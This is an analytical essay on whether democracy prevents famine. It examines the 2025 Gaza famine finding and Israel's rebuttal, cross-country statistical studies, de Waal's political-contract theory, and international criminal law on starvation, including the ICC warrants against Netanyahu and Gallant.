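Israel, which Freedom House rates Free, has competitive elections, but Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in them. Hamas, which rules Gaza, has not faced an election since 2006. Israel controls access to the territory, so its decisions largely determine how much food gets in. It imposed an almost total blockade on aid from early March to mid-May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Despite improved food security in Gaza, gains remain fragile* (2026).

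On 22 August the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) concluded that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It described the famine as "entirely man-made" and expected it to spread to two more governorates within weeks. It thought conditions in North Gaza were similar or worse but had too little evidence to classify the area. The Food Security Cluster (2025), a coordinating body for aid agencies, reported that more than half a million people across the Strip were in Phase 5.

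The formal finding was famine "with reasonable evidence", which means that analysts have direct evidence for two of the three thresholds and infer the third from other information (FEWS NET, 2025). In Gaza the third was the death rate, on which the original team of analysts could not reach a conclusion.

Israel's foreign ministry replied the same day that there was no famine and that the finding was based on "Hamas lies" (L'Orient Today's *Israel rejects IPC report, says 'no famine in Gaza'* (2025) carried the statement). A detailed rebuttal followed in September, COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025). COGAT is the Israeli military body that oversees aid to Gaza. The rebuttal makes these main objections:

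- The committee measured children's upper arms, with a famine threshold of 15 percent, instead of comparing weight with height, with a threshold of 30 percent. The arm measure is much easier to meet, and the full screening data for July gave only 12.2 percent.
- Many of the children measured were in hospitals or feeding programmes, so they did not represent the population.
- Two surveys in July put the share of households in extreme hunger at 36 and 12 percent, and the committee emphasised the higher figure.
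- A famine in Gaza City alone should have caused 100 to 200 deaths a day, and no source recorded anything close to that.

The IPC's rules allow arm measurements where a full survey is impossible, as it was in Gaza. But the rebuttal also points out that the IPC admitted on 30 August that the data in its annex were not the data it had used. Outsiders could not check the finding properly until then.

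The objection about deaths is the most serious, since famine means a surge of deaths. If 100 to 200 people a day had died from the start of July until the ceasefire in October, the total would have been 10,000 to 20,000. Gaza's health ministry recorded a few hundred deaths from malnutrition. It counted only deaths that reached hospitals and that doctors attributed to hunger, so it certainly missed some, but nobody knows how many.

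The evidence of severe hunger is stronger. According to IPC's *Gaza Strip* (2026), the number of children enrolled in treatment for acute malnutrition rose from about 2,700 in January 2025 to nearly 17,000 in August, then fell to about 2,900 by March 2026. Aid agencies expanded their nutrition programmes after the ceasefire, so a lack of treatment places cannot easily explain the fall.

In December 2025 the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine. By July 2026 it had classified the whole territory as in Crisis, two phases below Famine, and rated child malnutrition "acceptable" in the areas it could assess. It also warned that 90 percent of the population would face acute food insecurity without food aid. Israel rejected this report too. Its foreign ministry said that Israel did not restrict food and had let in more than 1.8 million tons since the ceasefire (Le Poidevin 2026, *Two-thirds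 of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements*).

At the end of 2026 there was no famine in Gaza, but about 1.4 million people were acutely hungry. ABC Color's *La falta de fondos y el invierno amenazan con agravar la crisis* (2026) reported in November that the World Food Programme was $436 million short for the next six months and was serving hot meals only every second day. OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) shows that the number of humanitarian trucks unloaded at the crossing fell from 2,198 in October to 1,419 in November, and attributes part of the decline in supplies to a lack of money. COGAT maintained in late November that enough food was entering Gaza (JNS, *Israel*, 2026).

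Gaza does not contradict the wording of Sen's claim, because the people who went hungry were not citizens of the democracy whose decisions affected them. Their position was closer to that of Bengalis under the British war cabinet in 1943. Israeli voters could have objected on their behalf, but in a July 2025 survey by the Israel Democracy Institute, nearly four in five Jewish Israelis said reports of famine in Gaza troubled them little or not at all. Most Arab citizens of Israel said they were troubled.

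Israel held a general election on 27 October 2026, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority. His main opponent, Gadi Eisenkot, said Israelis had voted against "the government of October 7 and draft evasion", referring to the Hamas attack of 2023 and exemptions from military service, according to The Indian Express' *Israel election results* (2026). One politician's remark is weak evidence of what moved voters, but it suggests that a government can lose an election after a food crisis for other reasons.

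### Why the protection failed

Lack of state capacity mattered most in Madagascar, and to a lesser extent in Malawi and Bangladesh. Sen assumed that even a poor government could afford to prevent famine, but all three governments needed foreign grain or money to do so. The donors did not depend on the votes of the hungry, so a poor government that is willing to act can still fail because donors delay.

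The press failed to prevent famine for different reasons in each country. In Madagascar and Niger, distance kept reporters from the villages for months. Malawian newspapers reported the hunger, but ministers and donors did not believe them. Sudan's newspapers could have covered the south but mostly wrote about other subjects, perhaps because their readers were northerners. More press freedom would have helped little there unless northern readers had cared about the Dinka in the south.

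Being in a minority is different from having no vote, although the two often go together. The rest of the United Kingdom could outvote the few Irish voters and their members of parliament. Many southern Sudanese had no chance to vote, and Gazans have no vote in Israel. A minority with the vote can bargain when the governing parties need its support, while people without the vote depend entirely on the sympathy of others.

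War is the most serious problem for Sen's argument because it can give rulers a reason to let people starve. The Sudanese government associated the Dinka with the rebels, so it had a reason to withhold relief from them. Voters may also accept hunger on the enemy's side as necessary for winning, or refuse to believe reports of it. In those cases, more publicity and more competitive elections do not necessarily lead to more food.

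Ireland and Sudan had the largest well-supported death tolls of the six, and in both, the victims were outside the group whose votes mattered. Where rulers needed the votes of the hungry, as in Malawi and Niger, relief came late but the tolls were probably much lower. Bangladesh does not fit this pattern if the high estimates of its death toll are right. Critics picked these cases because they looked like failures of democracy, so the cases cannot show how often democracies prevent famine.

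### Is the claim true by definition?

*Democracies and Famines* (2016), a chapter of the book *State Food Crimes*, quotes the strongest form of Sen's claim, that there has never been a famine "in a functioning multiparty democracy". The word "functioning" lets a defender make the claim true by definition, by saying that Sudan was not a functioning democracy because it let the Dinka starve, and that Bangladesh was not one because its relief failed.

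To avoid the circle, the test of democracy has to use facts that would have been the same if no famine had followed. One workable version counts a country as a democracy if it scored at least 6 on the Polity scale on the last 31 December before the worst year of the famine, and if Freedom House rated it at least Partly Free. It then needs a minimum number of deaths. Sen's "substantial" leaves this open, so any figure is somewhat arbitrary. At 100,000 deaths the cases come out as follows:

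- Ireland does not count, because the United Kingdom scored 3.
- Sudan counts, with a score of 7 and about 250,000 deaths.
- Bangladesh counts if the toll was above 100,000, which is likely, since it scored 8 at the end of 1973.
- Maharashtra in 1973 counts on Dyson and Maharatna's estimate of 130,000 deaths, since India scored 9.
- Madagascar, Malawi and Niger do not count, because nobody has credible evidence of so many deaths.

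By this test, the claim that no democracy has ever had a substantial famine is false. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, Niger would probably be another counterexample, and Malawi might be one, depending on its score and its death toll.

The test also exposes a fault in national scores. Sudan received a 7 although about half of its southern seats had no election. A better criterion would be whether the people at risk could vote in an election that the rulers could lose. This criterion follows from Sen's account of why rulers act, and it is not circular, because researchers can check it from electoral rolls and past results without knowing whether a famine followed. *Democracies and Famines* also supports it, since governments had denied the victims the vote and a free press in all four modern cases its book examines.

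Narrowing the claim this way makes it easier to defend, but also adds a testable prediction that elected governments will be much worse at preventing famine among people they control who cannot vote. Bengal and southern Sudan support this prediction. Under the narrower claim, Sudan is no longer a clear counterexample, and Maharashtra is a famine that the government mostly prevented. Bangladesh remains the hardest case, because historians dispute both how many people died and whether the opposition could have won in 1973.

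## What do comparisons across countries show?

Bangladesh, Sudan and the other disputed cases show that elected governments can preside over famines, but not whether they do so less often than autocracies. Answering that requires data on many countries, including those where a drought killed hardly anyone. Most researchers who have made such comparisons find fewer famine deaths under more democratic governments. But there are very few large famines to compare, and reclassifying a single one can reverse some of the results.

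### When doing nothing wins more support

Sen assumed that a government always loses support by letting people starve. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, pointed out that it can also lose support by providing relief. If it buys grain at home, everyone else pays more for food. If it seizes grain or lets in cheap imports, it angers farmers. Relief works and cash payments require taxes or debt. A government that cares only about staying in power therefore weighs the support it would lose among people whom relief leaves worse off against the support it would lose, by doing nothing, among the victims and people who sympathise with them or fear a similar fate.

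Suppose a country has 1,000 voters. A government that does nothing during a famine loses the votes of 80 percent of the people affected and 4 percent of everyone else. A government that provides relief keeps the votes of those affected but loses 8 percent of the others, who resent higher food prices.

| Situation | Votes lost by doing nothing | Votes lost by providing relief |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people affected | 63 | 78 |
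| 100 people affected | 116 | 72 |
| 30 affected, and news reports raise the loss among other voters from 4% to 10% | 121 | 78 |
| 30 affected, and free foreign grain cuts the loss from relief from 8% to 2% | 63 | 19 |

With these numbers, a government wins more votes by doing nothing whenever famine affects less than about 5 percent of the population. Small groups would therefore be the easiest to ignore, even though they would cost the least to save. The third row shows the incentive effect that Sen described.

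The example works only if enough voters resent the cost of relief. By one estimate, replacing half the income of the poorest tenth of the population costs 1.5 percent of national income, so helping 3 percent of the population would cost less than half a percent. A tax of that size seems very unlikely to lose a government 8 percent of the vote. A sharp rise in food prices might, so the theory is more convincing where the government must buy scarce grain at home for relief than where it can afford imports.

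Inaction costs a government even less support when the hungry are on the enemy's side in a civil war, as in Sudan.

Plümper and Neumayer thought that autocrats face the same choice but need the support of a much smaller elite. Its members rarely starve, but they may own farms or shops in the stricken region. An autocrat can compensate them individually and leave everyone else without help. An elected government usually has too many affected supporters to compensate individually, so it is more likely to offer relief to all. The theory predicts some famine deaths in democracies, but fewer than in autocracies. It also predicts that food aid will save more lives in democracies, because autocrats will divert more of it. In North Korea in the late 1990s, much of the aid went to officials and the army, and whole regions that the regime did not need for its survival got none.

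### Thirty-five famines

Plümper and Neumayer's test covered 130 countries outside the rich world from 1972 to 2000. Most of the death figures came from EM-DAT, a disaster database that a research centre in Belgium compiles from UN agencies, insurers, charities and the press. The data had about 2,400 observations, each covering one country in one year, but only 35 famines with any recorded deaths. Of these, 23 killed fewer than 1,000 people, and five killed 100,000 or more.

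Nine of the 35 famines occurred in democracies, defined here as countries with a Polity score above 6. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic, so about eleven would be expected if the type of government made no difference. This gap is too small to be strong evidence that democracies have fewer famines.

The death tolls differed more, averaging about 43,000 in the democracies and 82,000 in the autocracies. But this difference depends entirely on Bangladesh in 1974, which Plümper and Neumayer counted as an autocracy with 1.5 million deaths. Its score for that year reflects the emergency that began after the famine. Using the previous year's score instead changes the averages to about 190,000 for democracies and 25,000 for autocracies. Democracies would still have the higher average even if only 100,000 people had died in Bangladesh.

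Simple averages also ignore differences in income, war and the scale of the crisis. To allow for these, Plümper and Neumayer used a zero-inflated negative binomial model, which suits data that consist mostly of zeros and a few enormous numbers. One part of it uses rainfall and water supplies to estimate π, the probability that a country belongs to a group with no famine deaths at all. The other part estimates the number of deaths in the remaining countries. In simplified form,

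expected deaths = (1 − π) × exp(*b*<sub>1</sub> × democracy + *b*<sub>2</sub> × food aid × share affected + other factors).

The coefficient *b*<sub>2</sub> has one value for democracies and another for autocracies. Because of the exponential, a given change in any factor multiplies expected deaths by a fixed amount. The table converts the main coefficients into these multipliers, so 0.46 means 54 percent fewer deaths. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

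| Change, with other factors held constant | Expected deaths multiplied by | Range |
|---|---|---|
| one step up on Freedom House's seven-point political rights scale | 0.46 | 0.28–0.76 |
| one point up on the Polity scale | 0.86 | 0.74–0.99 |
| $100 more income per person | 0.54 | 0.46–0.65 |
| one step up on a scale of civil war intensity from 0 to 3 | 4.7 | 1.7–12.6 |

Taken literally, the Freedom House estimate implies that moving from the worst to the best political rights rating would prevent 99 percent of deaths. The Polity estimate is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant when Plümper and Neumayer used a simpler model that did not treat zeros separately, though the Freedom House estimate remained significant.

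They found a larger and more consistent difference in the effect of food aid. Their coefficients imply that if 16 percent of the population is affected, 100,000 tons of aid reduces expected deaths by about 95 percent in a democracy and by about half in an autocracy. The direction may be right, but the sizes are not credible, because the same estimates imply that each additional percentage point of the population affected more than triples deaths. Without aid, going from none to 16 percent would multiply deaths about 200 million times.

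The number of people affected is also a doubtful measure. EM-DAT defines them as people who need immediate assistance, and the count depends partly on what governments and relief agencies report. An elected government that wants aid may report more people in need than an autocrat would in the same drought. The elected government's relief would then seem to have saved more lives than it did.

The regression also did not test whether governments stay inactive because few people are affected. It measured deaths, which can occur when relief fails as well as when nobody sends any.

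In a later study, *Hunger rises as food aid falls*, Gamso compared 110 countries between 2000 and 2020 and found that sharp cuts in food aid led to more hunger in autocracies but not in democracies. He suggests that elected leaders try harder to make up for the lost aid. His result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each ton of aid does more good in a democracy, since losing aid should then hurt democracies more. Both could be correct, because Gamso measured general food insecurity, and a government that can replace aid in an ordinary year may be unable to do so in a famine.

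### Why other researchers get different answers

*State Legitimacy and Famines in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Sutter, 2011) describes two studies that reached different conclusions. Francesco Burchi found that democracies did better at preventing famine deaths in low-income and emerging countries. Olivier Rubin tried different models and variables and found no robust evidence that the type of government affects whether famines occur. These findings are partly compatible because Burchi's concerns deaths and Rubin's concerns the occurrence of famine. Plümper and Neumayer's data also show that democracies had famines almost as often as autocracies did, but with fewer deaths.

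Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Sutter considered death estimates too unreliable, so recorded only whether a country had a famine in a given year. The total was 126 famines in 36 African countries between 1980 and 2005, of which 32 were in democracies. But the list includes Botswana in 1982, although Dreze used Botswana as an example of successful famine prevention. It also includes South Africa in 1986 and 1988, when the black majority could not vote in national elections.

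Raffael Hueberli reached almost the opposite result in a 2025 essay for the World Peace Foundation. He counted 22 famines in Africa since independence and found only one in a democracy, in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, during the Boko Haram insurgency. Of the other 21, 13 occurred in autocracies without meaningful elections and eight in autocracies that held unfree elections. He included only major crises, which explains much of the difference from Sutter's total. He also used classifications from V-Dem, a research project based largely on expert ratings. Polity scored Sudan as a democracy in 1988, but Hueberli counted no Sudanese famine under a democratic government.

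Hueberli's numbers show how famines were distributed, not how likely each kind of government was to have one, so they support Sen less strongly than Hueberli suggests. Most African governments since independence have been autocratic, so most famines would have happened under autocrats even if democracy made no difference. In that case, if 15 percent of the years were democratic, there would be a 14 percent chance that at most one of 22 famines happened under a democracy.

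Some of the apparent benefit of democracy may come from having a capable state. Burchi found that among democracies, fewer people died where governments controlled corruption and worked effectively. But his governance data began only in 1996, so he had fewer than 500 observations. Sutter found fewer famines in African states with more legitimacy, measured by ethnic fragmentation and by how closely the state was rooted in the society it governed. The relationship held after accounting for rainfall, civil war and the quality of government.

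If capable states are also more likely to be democratic, a regression that leaves out state capacity overstates democracy's effect. But newspapers and elections may reduce corruption, and if they do, holding corruption constant removes part of that effect from the estimate. The data cannot show which error is larger.

"Democracy" also combines several things that may have different effects. Harris (2014) argues that much of the research on democracy and social outcomes depends on each author's preferred measure. One way around this is to estimate the effects of electoral competition, political participation and civil liberties separately. These estimates give no strong evidence that competition or participation prevents famine, but famines are considerably less likely where governments protect civil liberties. That would fit Sen's emphasis on the press, but the civil liberties score covers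 too many freedoms to show which of them matters.

### Famine and freedom of expression

In *Famine in the Dark*, a 2025 comparison for the World Peace Foundation, de Waal plotted famines against V-Dem's score for freedom of expression, which runs from 0 to 1. He found that the deadliest famines were clearly associated with low scores, most strikingly in China and North Korea. Few famines occurred in countries that scored above the average for sub-Saharan Africa or for the Middle East and North Africa.

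Malawi, Niger and southern Sudan in 1988 did not fit the pattern. The famines in Malawi and Niger killed fewer than the 100,000 people required for the foundation's main list. De Waal suggested that Malawi's government could do little, and that the victims in Niger and Sudan belonged to minorities with little political influence. When he included every case, almost all the famines in countries with above-average scores were in collapsed or very weak states, such as Somalia, or among minorities whom the authorities had targeted. Madagascar was also an exception, with a long drought and comparatively few deaths.

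India is harder to explain because its democracy score rose greatly after independence, yet de Waal's graph still includes famines in Bihar in 1966–67 and Maharashtra in 1973. He notes that Maharashtra's famine came as India was heading towards emergency rule. But emergency rule began only in June 1975, about two years after the drought, so it cannot explain the deaths.

De Waal concluded that the data confirmed the hypothesis that most famines "strike in the dark". The data do show an association, but he did not control for income or war. After seeing the exceptions, he attributed them to weak states or the persecution of minorities. Both are common enough that they could account for many exceptions to almost any rule. A stronger test would classify every country, including those that had no famine, by state capacity and treatment of minorities in advance.

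*Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025) describes the list as more of a "catalogue" than a dataset, because researchers estimated the deaths by inconsistent methods. The list also selects famines by total deaths, so it includes the Sahel famine of 1969–73, with an estimated 101,200 deaths, but omits the 1980 famine in Karamoja, Uganda, which killed up to 21 percent of the population but at most 50,000 people.

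### Hidden deaths, income and war

Closed governments can conceal deaths, which makes autocracies look safer than they are. If autocracies recorded only half of their famine deaths and democracies recorded all of theirs, autocracies with four times as many deaths as democracies would appear to have only twice as many. Plümper and Neumayer also left out North Korea for lack of data, although by one estimate 600,000 to 1 million people died in its famine between 1995 and 2000. Including it would almost certainly have strengthened their result.

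To test how much errors in the death figures mattered, Plümper and Neumayer re-estimated their model 1,000 times, each time altering about 15 percent of the figures at random by up to half. The effect of political rights changed little. This suggests only that small, random errors matter little. The highest estimate for Bangladesh is nearly sixty times the lowest, and deliberate concealment does not produce random errors. De Waal and colleagues add that research on famine mortality lapsed between the 1960s and the 1990s, especially in Africa. Most of the period that Plümper and Neumayer studied falls within that gap.

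Income can make democracy look more protective than it is. Rich countries are more often democratic and can buy food after a bad harvest, so they would have few famines whatever their politics. In *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines*, De Waal sorted 68 famines since 1870 by their immediate cause. All 16 that began with drought or another natural calamity struck countries with an income below $1,100 per person at 2011 prices, and the last occurred in the 1980s. The absence of such a famine in a rich democracy is therefore no evidence for Sen's claim. The useful comparisons are between poor countries, so Plümper and Neumayer were right to exclude the rich ones and control for income among the rest.

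Armed conflict set off 36 of the 68 famines, and 17 of Hueberli's 22 happened during wars. War can destroy both harvests and democratic institutions, which would produce an association between autocracy and famine even if neither caused the other, so researchers usually control for war. But if democracy also prevents some civil wars, controlling for war leaves out the lives it saved by preventing them.

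Famine can also change a government, as it did in Bangladesh. Using the previous year's political score avoids most of this problem, but it does not help when war or a failing economy is already weakening both the government and the food supply.

### Disasters that governments do not cause

Comparing deaths from earthquakes and storms avoids part of the difficulty, because a government's politics do not determine when these disasters happen. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. The result supports Sen's broader view that democracy protects people from disasters, but the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of elections from that of other features of well-governed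 countries, such as honest building inspectors.

An earthquake leaves no time to act once it begins, so most of the protection comes from enforcing building rules years earlier. In *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (2011), Philip Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper compared earthquakes of similar strength and location. They found fewer deaths in countries where strong earthquakes were more common, apparently because governments there had more reason to make buildings safe.

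The extra danger from earthquakes led to less improvement in poor or corrupt countries, in young democracies, and in autocracies without well-established ruling parties. Keefer and his co-authors attributed the political differences to weaker incentives to provide public goods. Voters in a new democracy may have little reason to believe a party that promises safer buildings. The party also has little reason to pay for them if it may not survive until the next earthquake.

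## Is famine a broken political contract, or a crime?

In the 1950s and 1960s, India was a young and very poor democracy, but its politicians already knew that a famine could discredit a government. Alex de Waal thinks this expectation was older than the elections. In *Social-Contract and Deterring Famine* (1996), he argued that Sen's claim about democracy holds only in India, where freedom from famine had become a right and rulers' legitimacy depended on respecting it. He calls this an anti-famine political contract. Such a contract does little for people with no power over the government that starves them, so some lawyers have proposed prosecuting the rulers responsible.

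### How famine became a test of legitimacy in India

The political contract is figurative. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, quotes de Waal's definition, in which the contract results from "a popular movement successfully articulating a new right" and making a reluctant government comply.

The British wrote India's Famine Codes as instructions to officials, and nationalists then used each failure of relief as evidence against British rule. In 1900 Romesh Chunder Dutt, a former president of the Indian National Congress, published open letters to the viceroy that blamed heavy land taxes for recent famines. The Bengal famine gave the movement its strongest case. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* (2018) opens with a poem in which hunger is a fierce goddess who eats the unjust and consumes their rule. Jawaharlal Nehru, who became prime minister in 1947, wrote from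 prison that the famine was the final judgement on British rule.

Sen assumed that the public would blame the government for a famine, and de Waal explains why Indians did. On his account, the nationalist movement had already created a public demand for famine prevention, and elections gave Indians a way to enforce it. Having led that movement, Nehru's party could hardly excuse a famine of its own.

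The hungry are usually too few and too weak to enforce a political contract against famine alone. De Waal (2000), in *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine*, concluded that the effectiveness of democratic institutions depends on political coalitions and their strategies. Rubin adds that famine has to remain a political issue even when no famine is occurring. De Waal does not count an autocrat's good relief programme as a contract unless the people have some capacity to enforce it. Ethiopia's authoritarian government handled the 2016 drought well. But from late 2020, during a war in the northern region of Tigray, the government and its allies kept most food out of the region for long periods, and many people starved.

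### Why de Waal blames aid agencies and economic reform

African governments also had anti-famine systems, and de Waal attributes their decline largely to free-market reforms and the international relief system. He argues that both made governments less accountable to their own people. If foreign lenders tell a government to cut spending or sell grain, ministers can blame the lenders for the result. Ministers can also leave feeding the hungry to foreign agencies, and people in need then have to appeal to donors they cannot vote out. Politicians in donor countries benefit too. In Tufts Now's *A new book by a Fletcher research professor details the history* (2018), de Waal says they assume that if they send humanitarians, "we don't need to deal with the politics".

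Ethiopia's history suggests that aid is only part of the explanation. Anger over the famine in Wollo helped army officers depose Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974. Ten years later, their own government faced another famine. *Famine Crimes in International Law* (Marcus 2003) quotes that government's foreign minister as calling food "a major element in our strategy against the secessionists". The emperor's fall had not created a contract that bound the officers, because no opposition party or free newspaper could hold them to account. Military rule explains the lack of a contract at least as well as foreign aid does. Withdrawing aid would also kill people long before it produced a popular movement.

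### What the contract predicts that Sen's account does not

Sen's version implies that protection begins as soon as a country has elections and a free press, while de Waal's implies that a new democracy without a popular movement against famine is still at risk. Malawi's 2002 famine is evidence against Sen's version, because it came eight years after the country's first multiparty election. According to Rubin, turnout in the 1999 election was 94 percent, the president won with 52 percent of the vote, and international observers judged the result acceptable. Malawi also had more than 20 newspapers in the 1990s, although the state controlled the main radio stations.

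Rubin thinks Malawi counts against de Waal too, because its government paid close attention to food security. But a priority that ministers set for themselves is not a contract in de Waal's sense. De Waal's defenders would still need evidence from before the famine that Malawi had no contract, for example that no government there had ever lost power because of hunger. Otherwise their argument would be circular, as the word "functioning" makes Sen's claim. Rubin attributes the famine to a breakdown in relations with donors just when a weak government depended on them. That fits de Waal's worry about dependence, although the immediate harm came from donors who held back aid.

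De Waal's theory also implies that protection could outlast competitive elections if rulers still feared the public. Bangladesh offers some support, although memories of the 1943 famine did not prevent another there in 1974. In a 2018 article in *Disasters*, Naomi Hossain argued that the country's devastating 1970 cyclone and the political upheaval that followed created a contract of this kind, which later governments had reason to respect. Generals ruled for most of the years from 1975 to 1990, yet the huge floods of 1987 and 1988 did not cause a famine like that of 1974. Better harvests and steadier food aid may explain part of the difference.

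Botswana is evidence against the claim that Sen's rule holds only in India. It had competitive elections and came through a long drought in the 1980s without a famine, though its independence movement had not grown out of anger over famine. *Famine Relief in Perspective* (Götz, Brewis and Werther, 2020) notes that a political voice for the poor is inherent in Sen's argument. De Waal's contract therefore works better as an explanation of why the public in some countries blames its government for famine than as a rival to Sen's theory.

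### Marcus's four degrees

The lawyer David Marcus argued that international courts should try officials who cause famines. He coined the word "faminogenic" for conduct that creates or helps to create famine, and graded such conduct by the official's state of mind.

| Degree | State of mind | What the government does | A crime, in Marcus's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | intent | uses hunger to exterminate a population | yes |
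| Second | recklessness | continues a policy after learning that it causes mass starvation | yes |
| Third | indifference | ignores mass hunger, though it could arguably respond | no |
| Fourth | incompetence or corruption | fails to respond effectively to a drought or price shock | no |

His formal definition of the first degree is broader than it appears in the table, because it covers anyone who "knowingly" creates or prolongs conditions that starve a significant number of people. An official who takes grain for export, knowing that the farmers will starve, fits that definition even if he does not want to exterminate them.

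The line between the second and third degrees is the hardest to draw. Mao's government kept taking grain after Peng Dehuai's warning, which looks reckless. The British war cabinet's refusal to send ships to Bengal looks more like indifference, but the colonial government had also removed boats and requisitioned rice. Whether British conduct was criminal on Marcus's scale depends on how much those measures contributed to the famine and what officials knew about their effects.

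Marcus chose not to base famine crimes on the human right to food. The main treaty on that right requires states only to realise it "progressively", within their available resources, so a government can have millions of undernourished citizens without clearly violating the treaty. His proposal attracted more interest from political scientists than from lawyers, according to *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025).

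### What international law forbids

Armies could once legally starve an enemy. The Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, expressly allowed it to cut off food to besieged garrisons, according to de Waal (2017) in *The end of famine?* In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg held that the German army's attempt to starve Leningrad had been lawful, though they wished the law were otherwise. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibited starving civilians as a method of warfare. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), made it a war crime.

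The crime is to intentionally starve civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of objects indispensable to their survival, including by wilfully blocking relief. De Waal points out in *What Mass Starvation Tells Us about World Peace* that these objects can include medicine, clean water and shelter. The legal scholar Tom Dannenbaum explains in the World Peace Foundation's *Tom Dannenbaum on international criminal law and starvation* that prosecutors do not have to show that anyone died. This helps them because the link between an order and a particular death is hard to prove.

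Intent is a bigger obstacle. A commander can say he was besieging enemy soldiers and that civilian hunger was a side effect. Under the Rome Statute's general rule, knowing that a result would follow in the ordinary course of events can be enough. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule applies to starvation or whether the commander must have wanted civilians to starve. On either reading, recklessness is not enough, so the provision does not cover all of Marcus's second degree.

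The International Criminal Court's war crime of starving civilians originally applied only to wars between states. In 2019 the court's 123 members approved an amendment that extends it to civil wars, which Dannenbaum describes as the first step towards closing a "consequential gap". But the amendment binds only members that ratify it, and most had not done so by 2025. Sudan is not a member of the court.

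Crimes against humanity can be committed in peacetime. They include extermination, which can mean depriving people of food to destroy part of a population. In 2018 a UN-backed court in Cambodia convicted two Khmer Rouge leaders of crimes against humanity that included deaths from hunger and overwork at labour sites some forty years earlier. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must show that a state or organisation had a policy of attacking civilians. Under the court's rules, a government's failure to act does not by itself prove such a policy, which makes neglect very hard to prosecute.

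In May 2018 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2417, condemning the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare and asking the Secretary-General to report quickly when conflict threatened to cause famine. The Council also noted that it can impose sanctions on those who obstruct relief, but any of its five permanent members can veto such sanctions.

### The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant

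The ICC first issued warrants for the war crime of starvation on 21 November 2024, against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, whom he had recently dismissed as defence minister. According to Israelinfo's *Почти невыездной премьер*, a Russian-language article on the second anniversary of the warrants, three judges unanimously found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men were responsible for starving civilians as a method of warfare, and for murder, persecution and other inhumane acts. The warrants cover 8 October 2023 to 20 May 2024, so they do not concern the famine that the IPC identified in 2025.

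The judges refused to add a charge of extermination because they could not find that the evidence met all its elements. They did accept a charge of murder over deaths from malnutrition and dehydration, including those of children. The number of deaths therefore matters less to the starvation charge than to the question of whether Gaza had a famine.

Israel says the International Criminal Court has no authority over a country that never joined it. *The court that forgot the law*, a November 2026 opinion article in JNS, argues that Palestine's statehood is too uncertain to give the court jurisdiction, that the Oslo Accords gave the Palestinian Authority no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis, and that Israel's own courts can deal with the allegations. It also claims that Netanyahu has immunity as a sitting head of government. The court's judges accepted jurisdiction over the Palestinian territories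 in 2021 by two votes to one.

Moore's *Netanyahu says his arrest warrant is a 'political shield'* (2026) reports that Netanyahu has also accused the former chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, of using the warrant as a "political shield" to distract attention from accusations of sexual misconduct against him. The Jewish Chronicle's *European Parliament awards ICC top human rights prize* reports that Khan denied the accusations, but the court's governing body upheld them and he lost his post in July 2026. Khan's removal does not settle the case against Netanyahu, because judges had reviewed the evidence and issued the warrants.

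By late November 2026 nobody had arrested either man. The court has no police, so it relies on its members to make arrests. Hungary let Netanyahu visit and later withdrew from the court (Common Dreams, *Netanyahu Skips Signing of 'Board of Peace' Charter*). In January 2026 he stayed away from a ceremony in Davos after Switzerland said it would in principle have to arrest him. In July he flew over several member states on his way to Washington (Justice in Conflict, *Obligations, up in the Air?*, 2026).

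The United States sanctioned individual judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and, on 9 October 2026, the court itself. In November an American federal judge upheld the president's power to sanction ICC judges but protected people who submit evidence to the court, according to *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* (JNS). The Israeli newspaper Haaretz had reported in May that the court had issued secret warrants for five more Israeli officials. The court made no immediate statement, according to *International Criminal Court issues secret arrest warrants for 5 Israeli officials* (Dincel, 2026).

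### Losing office or standing trial

Voters can remove a minister who misread the crop reports as easily as one who ignored them, because they do not have to prove what he intended. A parliament can remove either one within weeks. But voters might not act to protect people they regard as outsiders or enemies. Criminal law can protect those people in principle, but only if a court has jurisdiction, prosecutors can prove what a particular leader knew or wanted, and some government is willing to arrest him.

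The World Peace Foundation's *How can famines be ended?* attributes the great majority of modern famines to political and military decisions made without concern for people's wellbeing. If this is right, most of those responsible were reckless or indifferent, and prosecutors find such cases the hardest to win.

A warrant can also make relief harder to deliver. In March 2009, when the ICC issued one for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, over atrocities in Darfur, his government expelled 13 foreign aid agencies. Al-Bashir stayed in power until 2019, when protests that had begun over the price of bread helped to bring him down.

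Rubin argues that people in safe countries have an ethical duty to prosecute famine crimes as well as to give to charity. Most slow neglect would still go unprosecuted, because a government that leaves children undernourished year after year usually does not intend to starve them and is often not at war.

Foreign governments can also escape both penalties. Before the Somali famine of 2011, American anti-terrorism law limited the aid that could go to areas where militants might get it. The World Peace Foundation says that officials took ten months to find a way around the restrictions, and that acting sooner could have prevented 250,000 deaths. That number is probably too high, since it is nearly the whole estimated toll and the militants also obstructed relief. But Somalis could not vote against the American officials responsible for the delay, and a prosecutor would have struggled to show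 that those officials intended anyone to starve.

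## Do votes protect people who have little economic leverage?

A farm labourer in a democracy can vote against officials who neglect him, but he has little economic leverage if nobody wants to hire him. Economic leverage is the power a group has because the state or employers need its labour, taxes or military service. Maharashtra's government gave such labourers jobs during the drought, and farmers needed them again when the rains returned, but AI might permanently reduce the value of many people's work.

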